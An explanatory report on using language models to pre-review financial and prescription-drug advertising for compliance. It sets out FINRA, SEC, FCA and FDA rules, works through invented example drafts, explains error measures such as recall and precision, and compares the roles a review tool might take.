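# Can language models reliably pre-review financial and pharmaceutical advertising for compliance?

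## What pre-review is and how its accuracy is measured

Compliance pre-review means checking a draft advertisement against the rules before a responsible person approves it or the company publishes it. Brokers, fund managers and drug companies do this because the law holds their advertising to stricter standards than most. Investment advertisements must give a balanced account of risk and reward, and prescription drug advertisements must present the drug's dangers about as clearly as its benefits. Compliance officers and lawyers usually review the drafts, along with medical staff at drug companies. Firms now also give drafts to language models, AI systems that can read an advertisement and a rule and write a judgement on whether the advertisement breaks the rule.

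Two invented drafts show what the work consists of. The first promotes a mutual fund on the website of a US broker:

> **The Larkfield Growth Fund** returned 14% a year over the past three years. Put your savings to work and enjoy the same steady growth in the years ahead. *Larkfield Securities.* (Photograph: a retired couple on a sailing boat.)

The reviewer notes beside "14% a year" that the fund's own records show 14% for last year alone and 9% a year over three years. The next sentence must be removed because rule *2210. Communications with the Public* from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, forbids firms to imply that past performance will recur. The rule also requires a fund advertisement that quotes performance to give standardized returns, the maximum sales charge and the yearly expense ratio. This advertisement gives none of them and doesn't mention that the investor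 could lose money. These faults are ordinary. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* includes promissory claims, omitted information and risks that customers could easily overlook among its examination findings.

The second draft is a magazine advertisement for a drug:

> **Get your mornings back.** 7 in 10 people with arthritis responded to Ostrevan, with relief in as little as two weeks. Ask your doctor about Ostrevan. (Photograph: a woman of about sixty running on a beach. At the foot, in small grey type: "Ostrevan may cause serious infections.")

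Suppose the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved this imaginary drug only for adults with rheumatoid arthritis whom an older drug had not helped. Suppose too that the trial first measured symptoms at week 12 and counted anyone whose symptoms eased by a fifth as a responder. The reviewer then marks "arthritis" as too broad and "two weeks" as unsupported. "7 in 10" is true, but next to the headline and the photograph it suggests recovery, when the trial showed only modest relief. The line about infections is too faint and too far from the benefits. The advertisement also omits the generic name, the "brief summary" of risks, and a fixed sentence inviting readers to report side effects, all of which FDA's *Basics of Drug Ads* lists as compulsory in print. FDA's *Incorrect Product Claim Ad*, a faulty advertisement the agency made up to teach the public, has much the same defects, including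 a picture of a young girl in an advertisement for a drug meant only for adults.

### Advice, approval and surveillance

A pre-reviewer's comments are advice, which the copywriter may accept or dispute. The draft still needs approval from someone with authority. At a US broker-dealer that person is a registered principal, a supervisor who has passed the required examination. With some exceptions, a principal must approve each retail communication (written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days) before the firm uses it, and the firm must keep a record of the principal's name and the approval date. Regulatory Notice 26-14 (FINRA, July 2026) proposed letting firms decide, according to risk, which communications need this approval in advance. Drug companies use an internal medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review to decide whether to approve a draft.

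Regulators mostly review advertisements after they are published. Firms file many fund advertisements with FINRA within ten business days of first use, and in 2025 its staff took another 15 business days on average to respond, so a faulty advertisement can run for weeks before anyone outside the firm objects. The FDA approves drug advertisements in advance only in rare instances, according to FDA's *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*; companies normally send a copy when they first publish. A company may ask the agency's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) to comment on a draft, but this pre-review is not approval. OPDP also follows up complaints and writes to companies about misleading promotion already published, according to FDA's *The Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP)*.

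### Three kinds of check

The marks on the two drafts call for different amounts of judgement. The easiest check is whether a required statement is present. The sentence about reporting side effects, for example, has a fixed wording, so a simple text search would show whether it is there. Other requirements depend on what else the draft contains. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026), a paper from the US bank Capital One, gives the example of a rule that an advertisement for a fee waiver must state the date on which the fee will begin. The paper's sample draft offers a current account with "no monthly maintenance fees for the first six months". A customer could work out the date from this, but two careful reviewers could disagree about whether that is enough.

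Risk statements are harder still, because the reviewer has to know which risks belong there. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent FDA letters, includes a patient brochure for the cancer drug Alymsys. The brochure described how patients receive the drug by infusion but left out the reactions that infusion can cause and the risk of ovarian failure. A reviewer with the drug's official prescribing information could find both gaps by checking the brochure against the listed warnings.

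The second check compares a claim with its source to see whether the source supports it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) includes a prompt for checking medical notes that offers three labels: the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not address it. The model must ignore outside knowledge, so a plausible claim that the source never mentions does not count as supported. It must also label a claim "contradicted" if the claim states as fact something the source presents only as a possibility. By these labels, the fund's 14% is contradicted and Ostrevan's two weeks is not addressed.

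A citation can look sound but still fail this check. The Alymsys brochure told patients that "most side effects will resolve over time" and cited an American Cancer Society article. OPDP objected that the article, which was about targeted cancer therapy in general, did not substantiate the claim for Alymsys. Sometimes the figure is in the source, but the study is too weak to support the advertiser's claim. A web page for the heart drug Amvuttra gave a 36% lower risk of death over three and a half years. According to Covington, every patient on placebo had switched to the drug before that period ended, so the last part of it had no comparison group, and OPDP considered the claim misleading despite a disclaimer on the page.

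The hardest question is whether an advertisement misleads as a whole, since each sentence in it may be true. The website for Niktimvo, a treatment for a complication of transplants, reported that 75% of people (59 of 79) had a response, but all 59 responses were partial. The page defined "partial" and "complete", but OPDP still held that readers would come away with too favourable an impression. The law firm AGG concludes from the 2026 letters, in *Gimme Shelter*, that technically accurate statements can mislead if the presentation exaggerates benefits or obscures limits. OPDP also considers images, and objected to a television advertisement for the leukaemia drug Brukinsa partly because of its story, in which a worried woman crosses a narrow bridge and ends up smiling on a mountaintop.

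The right answer to this last check is often disputed. When OPDP objected to a video that described a diabetes drug as having the most approved uses in its class, Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2026) called the statements factual and wondered what was motivating the agency. Models also have trouble with this kind of judgement in other fields. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews made up of headlines and pictures, found that standard models often failed to notice when an omission made a preview misleading. It also found that models that reason at length before answering noticed more, but raised many more objections to harmless previews. News previews are not advertisements, and newer models may do better, but the task is similar because the reviewer has to work out what is missing and what an audience will wrongly assume.

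### How a language model judges a draft

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and often images, to predict how a passage continues. Further training teaches it to follow written instructions. A firm can have the model review an advertisement by sending it a prompt that contains an instruction, the text of a rule and the draft. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the task as estimating the probability that the content violates the policy. The operator then sets a threshold and counts any draft that scores above it as a violation. A lower threshold catches more violations but produces more false alarms.

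Purpura and colleagues had 460 requirements, so a first program picks the 50 closest in meaning to the draft. A language model then checks the draft against these one at a time, writing out its reasoning and ending with "True" for a violation or "False" for none. The first step found 89% of the relevant requirements on average. The model cannot catch violations of the rest because it never receives them.

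Other designs, such as *AdaGuard* (2026), put a numbered list of policies into one prompt and ask for a one-word verdict on each. A one-word verdict gives a human reviewer little to check. After each decision, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asks the model for a short explanation and the exact words of the policy it relied on. A compliance officer can compare the quotation with the rulebook in seconds. The quotation and explanation are weaker evidence of how the model reached its verdict, because the model writes them after it has decided.

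### Counting the errors

Suppose that a tool reviews 100 advertisements, 10 of which break a rule.

| | Tool flags it | Tool passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a violation | 8 | 2 (missed violations) | 10 |
| Compliant | 9 (false alarms) | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

*Prevalence* is the share of items that contain a violation (here 10 of 100, or 10%). *Recall* is the share of violations that the tool flags (8 of 10, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of compliant items that it passes (81 of 90, or 90%). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are violations (8 of 17, or 47%). Overall *accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89%, which is lower than the 90% a tool would score by passing everything.

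Ten violations in a hundred items is a realistic prevalence for finished material. FINRA's staff found 10% of the 172,898 retail communications that firms had to file after first use between 2023 and 2025 noncompliant, and 24% of the 4,501 that firms had to file before first use. Both figures include purely technical faults. A principal had approved these items before filing, so violations are probably more common in rough drafts. Tests of models often use a very different share of violations. Half of the items in Purpura and colleagues' test set are violations, and on such a set the tool in the table would have a precision of 89% with the same recall and specificity.

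Recall also depends on what is counted, so a recall figure means little unless its unit is stated. The Alymsys brochure had at least six separate faults. A tool that noticed only one of them would get full credit if recall were measured per advertisement, but at most one-sixth if it were measured per violation. Purpura and colleagues count pairs of one draft and one requirement, which is closer to counting violations.

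### Commenting, sorting and clearing

Whether the tool in the table is reliable depends on the job the firm gives it. Suppose first that it only adds comments and a person still reads all 100 drafts. The two missed violations do little harm as long as the person reads as carefully as before. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking, makes that less certain. Staff will notice the nine false alarms, because more than half of the flagged drafts have nothing wrong with them. A good commenting tool makes remarks that are mostly right and quick to verify. Purpura and colleagues have this role in mind. They want human supervision, and they show the model's reasoning so that the user can reject it.

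A sorting tool sends work into queues. The 17 flagged drafts might go to a senior reviewer and the other 83 to a junior one for a quick look. The two missed violations then matter more, because they get only the quick look, and the nine false alarms take up some of the senior reviewer's time. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) uses language models for this kind of sorting. A sorting tool can also have a queue for doubtful cases. To grade difficulty, *AdaGuard* put each question to three models 32 times apiece and counted a case as difficult for a model when fewer than 85% of that model's answers agreed. A firm could use the same measure of agreement to decide which drafts a person should read in full.

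If the tool clears advertisements alone, the 83 it passes go straight to the public, including two that break the rules. That is about 2.4% of what the firm publishes, compared with 10% if nothing is reviewed. Whether this is good enough depends on how serious the two breaches are, since a forgotten link matters far less than an undisclosed fatal side effect. If a thousand advertisements share a non-compliant sentence that the model misses, it may well pass them all. FINRA's current rule doesn't allow the tool to clear advertisements alone where a principal must approve them, and FINRA reports complaints that this requirement fits badly with extensive use of AI to review or approve communications.

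A tool that works alone also has to give the same verdict when only the wording of the rule changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which a DeepSeek model judged whether another AI system had broken a safety policy by paraphrasing material from a public health website. The model's verdict was "safe" all three times, and "safe" again when the researchers put the policy in the passive voice. The verdict changed to "unsafe" when they moved an exception about authorization to the front, which did not change the policy's meaning. This is a single case from another field, but a compliance department that reworded its rules without changing their meaning could likewise find that advertisements that used to pass now fail.

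## What the rules for financial advertising require and how people review it

Most of the marks on the Larkfield draft are based on FINRA's Rule 2210, which covers nearly everything a US broker-dealer writes to investors. Its general standards require communications to be fair and balanced and to give the reader "a sound basis for evaluating the facts" about an investment. They prohibit any false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading claim. "Promissory" means wording that amounts to a promise, such as Larkfield's "enjoy the same steady growth". Leaving out a material fact also breaks the rule if the omission makes the rest misleading in context.

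FINRA also lets a firm put information in a footnote only if this does not hinder the investor's understanding. The firm must consider who will read the communication and give explanations that suit them, so a paragraph about options written for pension fund managers may not meet this standard on a public website. The wording must also be consistent with the fact that prices fluctuate and that dividends and yields are uncertain.

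None of these standards has a numerical test. Rule 2210 also has narrower provisions for particular kinds of content, and a reviewer can use many of them as a checklist.

| Content | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Comparison of two investments | Disclose all material differences, including costs, liquidity, safety and tax where they apply |
| Testimonial about the firm's advice or performance | Say prominently that other customers' experience may differ, that it guarantees nothing about the future and, if the firm paid more than $100 for it, that it is a paid testimonial |
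| "Tax-free" income | Say which income taxes apply or do not apply, unless the income is free of all of them |
| Illustration of taxable against tax-deferred growth | Use the same amount and the same assumed return for both, at most 10% a year |
| Fund performance in a print advertisement | Put the standardized returns, maximum sales charge and expense ratio in a prominent text box |
| Home page for retail investors | Link to BrokerCheck, FINRA's public register of brokers |

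Even the checklist is partly open to interpretation. A program can check whether a testimonial includes the three required statements, but someone has to decide whether they are prominent and which differences between two funds are material.

### From draft to file

Suppose the copywriter at Larkfield Securities corrects the mutual fund advertisement and the compliance officer has no more comments. The draft then goes to a registered principal, who must hold the right qualification for the product. The Series 26 registration covers investment company products such as mutual funds, so a principal with only that registration can approve Larkfield's advertisement. That principal could not approve an advertisement for a business development company, according to FINRA's answers to common questions about the rule. Business development companies invest in small and medium-sized businesses and resemble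 funds, but they do not register as investment companies.

If the firm files the advertisement with FINRA before using it, the principal must approve it before it is filed. Larkfield may instead publish first and file within the usual ten business days. The filing includes the date of first use, the date of approval, and the principal's name, title and registration number.

Larkfield would sometimes have to file an advertisement at least ten business days *before* use. A firm in its first year of FINRA membership must do this if the advertisement will appear on a website, in a newspaper, on television or in another public medium. Any firm must do it if the advertisement ranks the fund against its rivals in a category that the fund's own underwriter created. For such a ranking, Larkfield would also have to send the underlying data, and could not use the advertisement until it had made any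 changes FINRA's staff specified. The staff can also require advance filing from a firm that has departed from the standards.

FINRA staff write back about each filing to say whether the advertisement appears consistent with the rules and, if not, why. According to FINRA, these letters commonly address misleading language, inadequate risk disclosure and the presentation of performance. A firm can upload a corrected version without paying a second filing fee. It may say "Reviewed by FINRA" or "FINRA Reviewed" in its advertising, but it may not suggest that FINRA endorses the product.

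Besides the record of approval, Larkfield must keep a copy of the advertisement and the dates it was first and last used. If the advertisement contains a chart or a statistical table, the file must also show where the information came from, so a later reviewer can trace a graph to the fund's accounts without asking the person who made it.

When the firm updates the returns next quarter, it does not have to file the advertisement again if it changes only the figures in a template it has already filed. A new colour scheme or a change in the fund's name does not require a new filing either. These exceptions apply only to filing, so a principal still has to approve the version with the new figures.

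Some material, such as general market commentary or a factual explanation of retirement accounts, needs neither advance approval nor filing because it does not recommend an investment or promote the firm's products or services. The firm supervises such material under written procedures, much as it supervises letters to individual customers. A notice telling employees that their retirement plan will replace one fund with another usually falls outside the approval and filing requirements, but if the firm adds a headline promoting the new fund, it generally has to file the notice. A reviewer may therefore have to decide whether a text is promotional before deciding what else to check. FINRA's July 2026 proposal on advance approval would change this process but not the content standards.

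### The SEC's rule for investment advisers

A broker-dealer buys and sells investments for customers, while an investment adviser charges for advice or for managing money. Many US firms do both. Advisers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that also oversees FINRA, must follow the SEC's Marketing Rule when they advertise. Much of that rule resembles Rule 2210. An adviser may not make untrue statements or misleading omissions, or discuss benefits without fair and balanced treatment of the material risks.

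The Marketing Rule is more explicit about evidence. An adviser may state a material fact only if it has a reasonable basis for believing it can substantiate the fact when the SEC asks. When the SEC adopted the rule in December 2020, it said it would presume that an adviser who could not produce support on demand had no reasonable basis.

How a reviewer checks a statement depends on what kind of statement it is. If an adviser writes "our portfolio managers have an average of 20 years' experience", the reviewer can ask for a list of the managers and their career dates. "We put our clients first" offers little to document, but it could still mislead if, for instance, the adviser earned commissions on the products it recommended and did not mention them. "Our research process is among the most thorough in the industry" falls between the two, because it sounds like praise but implies that someone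 has compared the processes.

The Marketing Rule does not require anyone to approve an advertisement before use. In 2019 the SEC proposed requiring a designated employee to do so, but it dropped that requirement from the final rule. Advisers must have written compliance policies and a chief compliance officer, and they must keep copies of their advertisements. However, they choose who reads the drafts and when. Unlike broker-dealers, they do not routinely file advertisements for review.

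Some breaches of the Marketing Rule cannot be detected from the advertisement alone. The rule treats projected and targeted returns as "hypothetical performance", which an adviser may advertise only if it has adopted policies to ensure that the figures are relevant to the audience's likely finances and goals. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, reports that the SEC fined five advisers in 2024 for advertising hypothetical performance without those policies. A reviewer who had only the draft could check every figure and still miss the violation, because the draft does not show whether the adviser has adopted the policies.

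### The UK regime

Section 21 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids anyone, in the course of business, to communicate an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity, unless they are an authorised firm or an authorised firm has approved the content. Such a communication is usually called a financial promotion, and it can be in any medium, including a brochure or an influencer's post. A breach is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, and customers who invested as a result may be able to recover their money. A separate order exempts some communications, including certain ones aimed at investment professionals.

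The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading". Under its handbook, a promotion should make clear if a product puts the customer's capital at risk. If it quotes a yield, it should give a balanced impression of the short-term and long-term prospects. The firm may not disguise or play down important warnings, and it must write promotions that the average member of the intended audience is likely to understand. For many high-risk investments offered to ordinary investors, the FCA prescribes a warning that begins "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest."

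An authorised firm can issue its own promotions without outside approval, but it must make sure they comply. A start-up that is not authorised usually needs an authorised firm to approve any advertisement of its shares to the public. Until February 2024, any authorised firm could do this. Now a firm needs specific permission from the FCA to approve other people's promotions, unless the promotion is for a company in its own group or one of its appointed representatives (agents whose regulated business it is responsible for), or the firm prepared the promotion itself.

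The approving firm must confirm that the promotion meets the FCA's rules and have enough expertise in the product to judge this. It must also monitor the promotion after approving it, and withdraw approval if the promotion stops complying. For example, a claim that a bond's interest rate is "better than any savings account" may be accurate when approved but become false within months. In Britain the approver is legally a firm, whereas a US broker-dealer has to record the name of the individual principal who approved the advertisement.

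### Three claims

The corrected Larkfield advertisement says that the fund "returned 9% a year over the past three years". The reviewer first checks this *past performance* claim against the fund's records. For a US broker-dealer's advertisement, the reviewer then looks for the required cost figures and standardized returns, which cover one, five and ten years, or the life of the fund if it is younger. An adviser that advertises the results of its clients' accounts must show returns after fees wherever it shows returns before fees. In Britain, the figures must normally cover five years, or the whole period available if that is shorter. They must not be the most prominent feature of the promotion, and they must carry a warning that past performance is not a reliable guide to the future.

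Nearly all of that is looking things up, but reviewers need judgement to assess emphasis. Larkfield's fund made 14% last year and averaged 9% a year over three years, so it averaged only about 6.6% in the two earlier years. A headline reading "14% last year" would be true, but even with the standardized returns in their proper box beneath it, a reader might overestimate what the fund usually earns. The SEC's rule forbids advisers to include or exclude periods in a way that is not fair and balanced, but it gives no formula for deciding when a choice of period is unfair.

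A reviewer has no figure to check when an advertisement calls the fund *low risk*, and none of the three sets of rules defines how small the risk must be. Under Rule 2210, the reviewer has to judge whether the claim is unwarranted or inconsistent with the way prices fluctuate. The phrase would be hard to defend for a fund that holds shares in small technology companies, and easier for one that holds government bonds maturing within months. A corporate bond fund falls in between, since it is usually less risky than a share fund but riskier than an insured savings account. If the copywriter changes the phrase to "lower risk than shares", the claim becomes a comparison, and the firm must disclose the material differences between the two investments.

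An adviser's reviewer would also have to decide whether "low risk" is a statement of fact. If it is, the adviser needs evidence, which might include the size of past losses and the quality of the holdings. Under the FCA's guidance, firms should not call a feature "guaranteed", "protected" or "secure", or use a similar term, unless the term can be a fair description and the firm gives the information needed to make it one. Reviewers could disagree about whether "low risk" is a similar term. Of the three claims, this one depends most on the reviewer's judgement.

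The third claim, "The fund aims to earn 8% a year," is a *projected return*. *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing* (Gayed, 2026) quotes the SEC as confirming that FINRA's ban on projections extends to target returns, so for now a reviewer strikes the sentence from a broker-dealer's public website. The current rule's three exceptions are price targets in research reports, certain investment analysis tools and hypothetical illustrations of mathematical principles.

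The exception for mathematics can be difficult to apply. "At 8% a year, $10,000 grows to about $21,600 in ten years" is a correct statement about compound interest, and a firm could use it in a leaflet on saving. If the same sentence appears under a fund's name, readers will probably take it as a forecast for that fund, which the exception does not allow. A human or machine reviewer who saw only the sentence could not tell which case applied.

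The other regimes treat projections less strictly. Advisers may show targets to a suitable audience under the conditions described above. UK firms may generally publish a forecast if reasonable assumptions and objective data support it and the promotion warns that forecasts are not a reliable guide to future performance. In a US company with both an advisory and a brokerage arm, the advisory arm may therefore sometimes send a client a target that the brokerage arm may not.

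### The new exception for projections

That difference will soon narrow. On October 15, 2026, the SEC approved a FINRA filing, SR-FINRA-2026-004, that adds a fourth exception to the ban. The exception takes effect on February 1, 2027, according to FINRA's *Notices*.

FINRA first raised the idea in 2017. The SEC's staff approved a narrower version, limited to specified sophisticated investors, in July 2024, but the commission suspended the approval days later to review it. FINRA filed the present version in February 2026. It will let a broker-dealer give projected performance or a target return for a security, a portfolio or an investment strategy. The firm must have written policies designed to ensure that the communication is relevant to the audience's likely financial situation and investment objectives. It must also explain the criteria and assumptions behind the number and the risks and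 limitations of relying on it, and record where the number came from.

The February text required more of firms, which had to have a reasonable basis for the assumptions, keep written records to support it, and say whether a projection was net of expected fees and why actual results might differ. Morgan Lewis' *Unfinished Business* (2026), a law firm's comparison written in March, concluded that the proposal did not fully align with the Marketing Rule. Industry groups told the SEC that the reasonable-basis requirement was duplicative, burdensome or unclear. FINRA then removed all of these express requirements and added the duty to record the source.

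FINRA (2026) argued in the amended filing that the deletions change little because the general content standards already prohibit unreasonable projections. It had not identified any case in which a projection without a reasonable basis could comply. It added that those standards might still require firms to disclose fees. The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents fund companies, urged prompt adoption. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, objected that the amendment removed virtually all of the original safeguards. State securities regulators had already asked for tighter limits. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*, they wanted firms to give projections to retail investors only alongside a recommendation, and only if those investors had the expertise and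 resources to understand the risks.

The deletions make the reviewer's job harder, though FINRA may be right that the legal duty is much the same. For example, if a fund targets 8% a year before fees of 1.5 percentage points, $10,000 would grow over ten years to about $21,600 at 8%, but only to about $18,800 at the 6.5% left after fees. Under the February text, a reviewer could fault a draft simply for lacking a statement about fees, whereas under the approved text the reviewer has to decide whether the omission makes that particular communication misleading. Gayed, who supports part of the change, would have kept the fee disclosure because a target before fees and a target after fees are different promises.

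The intended audience raises a similar problem. FINRA has said that projections should go only to investors with the resources and financial expertise to evaluate them, and that they are generally unsuitable for the mass market. The text of the new exception omits this and mentions only relevance to the audience's likely financial situation and objectives. A language model given the exception and the Larkfield draft, but not FINRA's explanation, might well conclude that an 8% target on a public website was acceptable as long as the assumptions appeared beside it.

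Many broker-dealers share projections that fund sponsors have prepared. Almazora reports that FINRA expects the broker-dealer to evaluate the source, assess whether the available information supports the projection, and check the presentation against the content standards, but does not generally expect it to verify every assumption. A reviewer therefore needs the sponsor's supporting material as well as the draft.

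Firms that are also advisers can reuse some of their existing work because the new conditions closely follow those in the Marketing Rule. But the SEC warned that disclosures that satisfy the Marketing Rule will not automatically satisfy Rule 2210, and FINRA declined to say that an adviser's records would always meet the broker-dealer requirements.

A broker-dealer preparing a February campaign for wealthy clients has to review the drafts in December and January against a version of Rule 2210 that is not yet in force. Until that version takes effect, the firm still has to remove target returns from anything it publishes. A review tool that still used the old text in February would reject target returns that the rule had begun to allow. If the firm loaded the new text too early, the tool could approve them while the ban still applied.

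## What the rules for drug advertising require and how people review it

Reviewers of drug advertising, unlike reviewers of fund advertising, can compare a draft with a text that the regulator has approved. When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves the labelling. The main part of the labelling is the prescribing information, a document for doctors that sets out the drug's uses, doses and dangers. Under the FDA's *21 CFR Part 202*, the regulation on prescription drug advertising, an advertisement may not recommend or suggest a use that is not in the labelling.

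Sometimes the reviewer only has to compare the advertisement with the drug's prescribing information. Covington describes a video for doctors about Photofrin, a light-activated cancer drug. The narrator said that debridement, or clearing away dead tissue, "may be performed if residual tumor remains", but the prescribing information calls it mandatory because the debris can block the patient's airway.

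Implied uses are harder to spot than stated ones. Two emails promoting Sucraid, which treats a rare enzyme deficiency, asked doctors whether they had patients with unresolved "IBS-like symptoms". OPDP objected that this implied the drug could treat irritable bowel syndrome, although the emails never said so and gave the approved use in full at the bottom.

A company may still advertise facts that the labelling omits, such as the results of a longer follow-up. Under FDA guidance from 2018, a claim is "consistent with" the labelling if it concerns the same disease, patients and dose, does not make harm more likely, and still lets doctors use the drug safely by following the approved directions. The company also needs sound evidence for the claim.

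### Risks beside benefits

The "brief summary" in a print advertisement covers the drug's effectiveness as well as its risks. It is often long because the regulation requires the company to disclose each side effect and contraindication in the labelling that relates to the advertised use. A contraindication is a circumstance in which a patient should not take the drug. The company may not write "blood dyscrasias" in place of three named blood disorders unless the labelling does.

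Fair balance is a separate requirement, which an advertisement meets if its account of the risks is comparable in depth and detail to its claims of benefit. The reviewer also has to compare how prominent and readable the two are, considering type, layout, contrast, headlines and white space. On the home page for Lucemyra, a drug for opioid withdrawal, the benefits were visible but visitors had to click on a heading to see the side effects. A text search would have found the risk information on that page, but OPDP held that the layout played down the risks.

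Other rules combine a measurement with a judgement. The letters of a drug's generic name must be at least half as large as those of the brand name, which anyone can check with a ruler. The generic name must also have a prominence "commensurate" with the brand name's, but the regulation gives no way to measure prominence.

Television and radio advertisements must include a spoken "major statement" of the most important risks. FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) added standards for this statement. Its language must be easy for consumers to understand, and its audio must be at least as clear as the rest of the advertisement's. Television advertisements must also show the whole statement or its key phrases on screen, word for word, as they are spoken. The advertisement must not contain anything else likely to interfere with comprehension of the statement.

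A reviewer can check the on-screen text against a transcript. OPDP faulted television advertisements for Brukinsa and the Wegovy weight-loss pill partly because the text included information that the voiceover did not. It is harder to judge what distracts a viewer. In its Brukinsa letter of May 2026, FDA objected that the advertisement presented the risks at the emotional peak of the story about the bridge, while the woman high-fived her friend and looked at mugs and key chains in a gift shop. FDA had made the same objection to an earlier Brukinsa advertisement about a man and his family.

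### The evidence behind a claim

The regulation lists twenty practices that make an advertisement misleading and thirteen more that may make it misleading. Many concern the misuse of evidence. A company may not present results from animals as if they had proven clinical significance, or cite a reference that does not support the claim. It also may not treat a finding of "no significant difference" as proof that two drugs work equally well, since a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

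The regulation usually requires efficacy claims to be supported by "substantial evidence", which means adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. Under the 2018 guidance, claims that are consistent with the labelling can rest on weaker evidence than the FDA would need to approve a drug, but that evidence must be scientifically appropriate and statistically sound.

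A claim that one drug is safer or more effective than another needs substantial evidence or substantial clinical experience showing that advantage. Separate placebo-controlled trials of the two drugs seldom provide this evidence, because their patients and methods may differ.

Even a direct comparison between drugs can be disputed. The Brukinsa advertisement reported that 7% of patients on Brukinsa developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, against 17% on a rival drug in the same trial. FDA acknowledged that the difference met the significance criteria set before the trial, but considered the comparison misleading because the trial was not sufficiently powered (roughly, not large enough) to demonstrate a clinically meaningful difference. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about this, because low power mainly makes a trial likely to miss a real difference, and this trial found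 one. However, underpowered comparisons that do reach significance tend to exaggerate the size of the effect.

An advertisement can imply a comparison without naming the other product. The Wegovy advertisement used the phrases "live lighter" and "a way forward". FDA read them, in context, as implying that the pill produced more weight loss than similar drugs and brought emotional relief. The trial had compared the pill only with a placebo.

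### When the FDA sees the material

The main exception to filing at first use is for drugs with *accelerated approval*. The FDA grants this approval based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before trials have confirmed that patients live longer or feel better.

| Material | When the company sends it |
|---|---|
| Most advertisements and other promotional pieces | At first use, with Form FDA 2253 |
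| Accelerated approval: material for the first 120 days on the market | Before the FDA approves the drug |
| Accelerated approval: later material | At least 30 days before first use, unless the FDA says otherwise |
| Any draft on which the company wants an opinion | Before use, voluntarily |
| Advertisements for a drug whose maker has failed to publicise a newly reported risk of death or serious harm | Before use, and the company must wait for approval |

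Only the last row involves formal approval of the advertisement, and it applies after the FDA has warned the company that the risk must appear in its advertising. A favourable opinion on a draft submitted voluntarily still gives some protection, because if the FDA later changes its opinion, it must tell the company and allow reasonable time for correction before taking action.

FDA Law Blog's *Bipartisan Push for FDA “Pre-Review” of DTC Drug Ads* explains that federal law also lets the FDA review television drug advertisements before broadcast, a power the agency has never fully put into effect. The FDA published draft guidance on a review programme in 2012 but never proposed the rule to implement it. Senators Durbin and Marshall have urged the agency to review advertisements in advance, because some companies may regard letters sent after an advertisement has run as a routine part of doing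 business.

### A sales aid in MLR review

Suppose the makers of Ostrevan, the imaginary arthritis drug, want a sales aid, a leaflet that their representatives will show to rheumatologists. US law classes the leaflet as labelling, and the representatives must supply the full prescribing information with it. The marketing team uploads the draft to a review system and links every claim to a passage in a reference, usually by marking the exact lines, so that reviewers can open the passage beside the claim.

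| Claim in the draft | Linked passage |
|---|---|
| "7 in 10 patients responded by week 12" | Main trial: symptoms eased by at least a fifth in 70% of patients on Ostrevan and 42% on placebo |
| "More patients respond than with Belmirol" | A separate trial of Belmirol, an imaginary rival: 58% responded |
| "Responses last for two years" | Follow-up article: 81% of patients still in the study at two years had a response |

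The *medical* reviewer, often a doctor or pharmacist, checks whether the studies support the claims. The first figure is correct, but the draft should give the placebo result, since only 28 more patients per hundred responded on Ostrevan than on placebo. It should also define "response." The reviewer rejects the second claim because the two trials enrolled different kinds of patients.

The *legal* reviewer also wants the Belmirol claim removed, because the rival company could sue for false advertising. Legal reviewers look for other liabilities too, such as a photograph used without permission or a gift to doctors that might count as an illegal inducement to prescribe.

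The *regulatory* reviewer compares the draft leaflet with the labelling and the FDA's rules. Like the magazine advertisement, the leaflet describes the patients too broadly and puts the infection warning too far from the benefits. This reviewer also looks at recent OPDP letters and often arranges the filing of Form FDA 2253. Companies divide the work differently, and the three reviewers' concerns overlap.

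The medical and regulatory reviewers disagree about the third claim. After week 24, every patient in the trial took Ostrevan, so the later results have no comparison group. The 81% figure also leaves out patients who had left the study, perhaps because the drug had stopped working. The medical reviewer argues that rheumatologists understand such studies and would be satisfied with a clear note about the limits, but the regulatory reviewer wants to delete the claim.

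A real case supports the regulatory reviewer's view. In September 2025, FDA objected to a sales aid for Pemazyre, a bile duct cancer drug, that reported "disease control" in 82% of patients. The sales aid showed how the company calculated the figure and cited published articles. Of the 88 patients whose disease counted as controlled, 38 had tumours that disappeared or shrank substantially. The other 50 had stable disease, but because every patient in the trial took Pemazyre, nobody could tell whether the drug had kept their tumours stable.

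The leaflet also acknowledged that the results might reflect the natural course of the disease instead of the effect of treatment. FDA replied that disclosing this limitation did not correct the misleading suggestion. It made the same objection to the survival figures, which it called uninterpretable without a comparison group. A reviewer who checked only whether each number matched its reference would have passed them all.

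FDA rules do not require MLR review or specify whose opinion prevails, so companies set their own procedures. Commonly, all three reviewers must agree before the piece goes out, and disputes they cannot settle go to more senior managers. The managers might delete the two-year claim, send the draft to OPDP and wait for its comments, or accept the risk. Once everyone has approved a corrected version, the company gives it an identifying code and usually an expiry date, so that staff can withdraw it when the evidence or the labelling changes.

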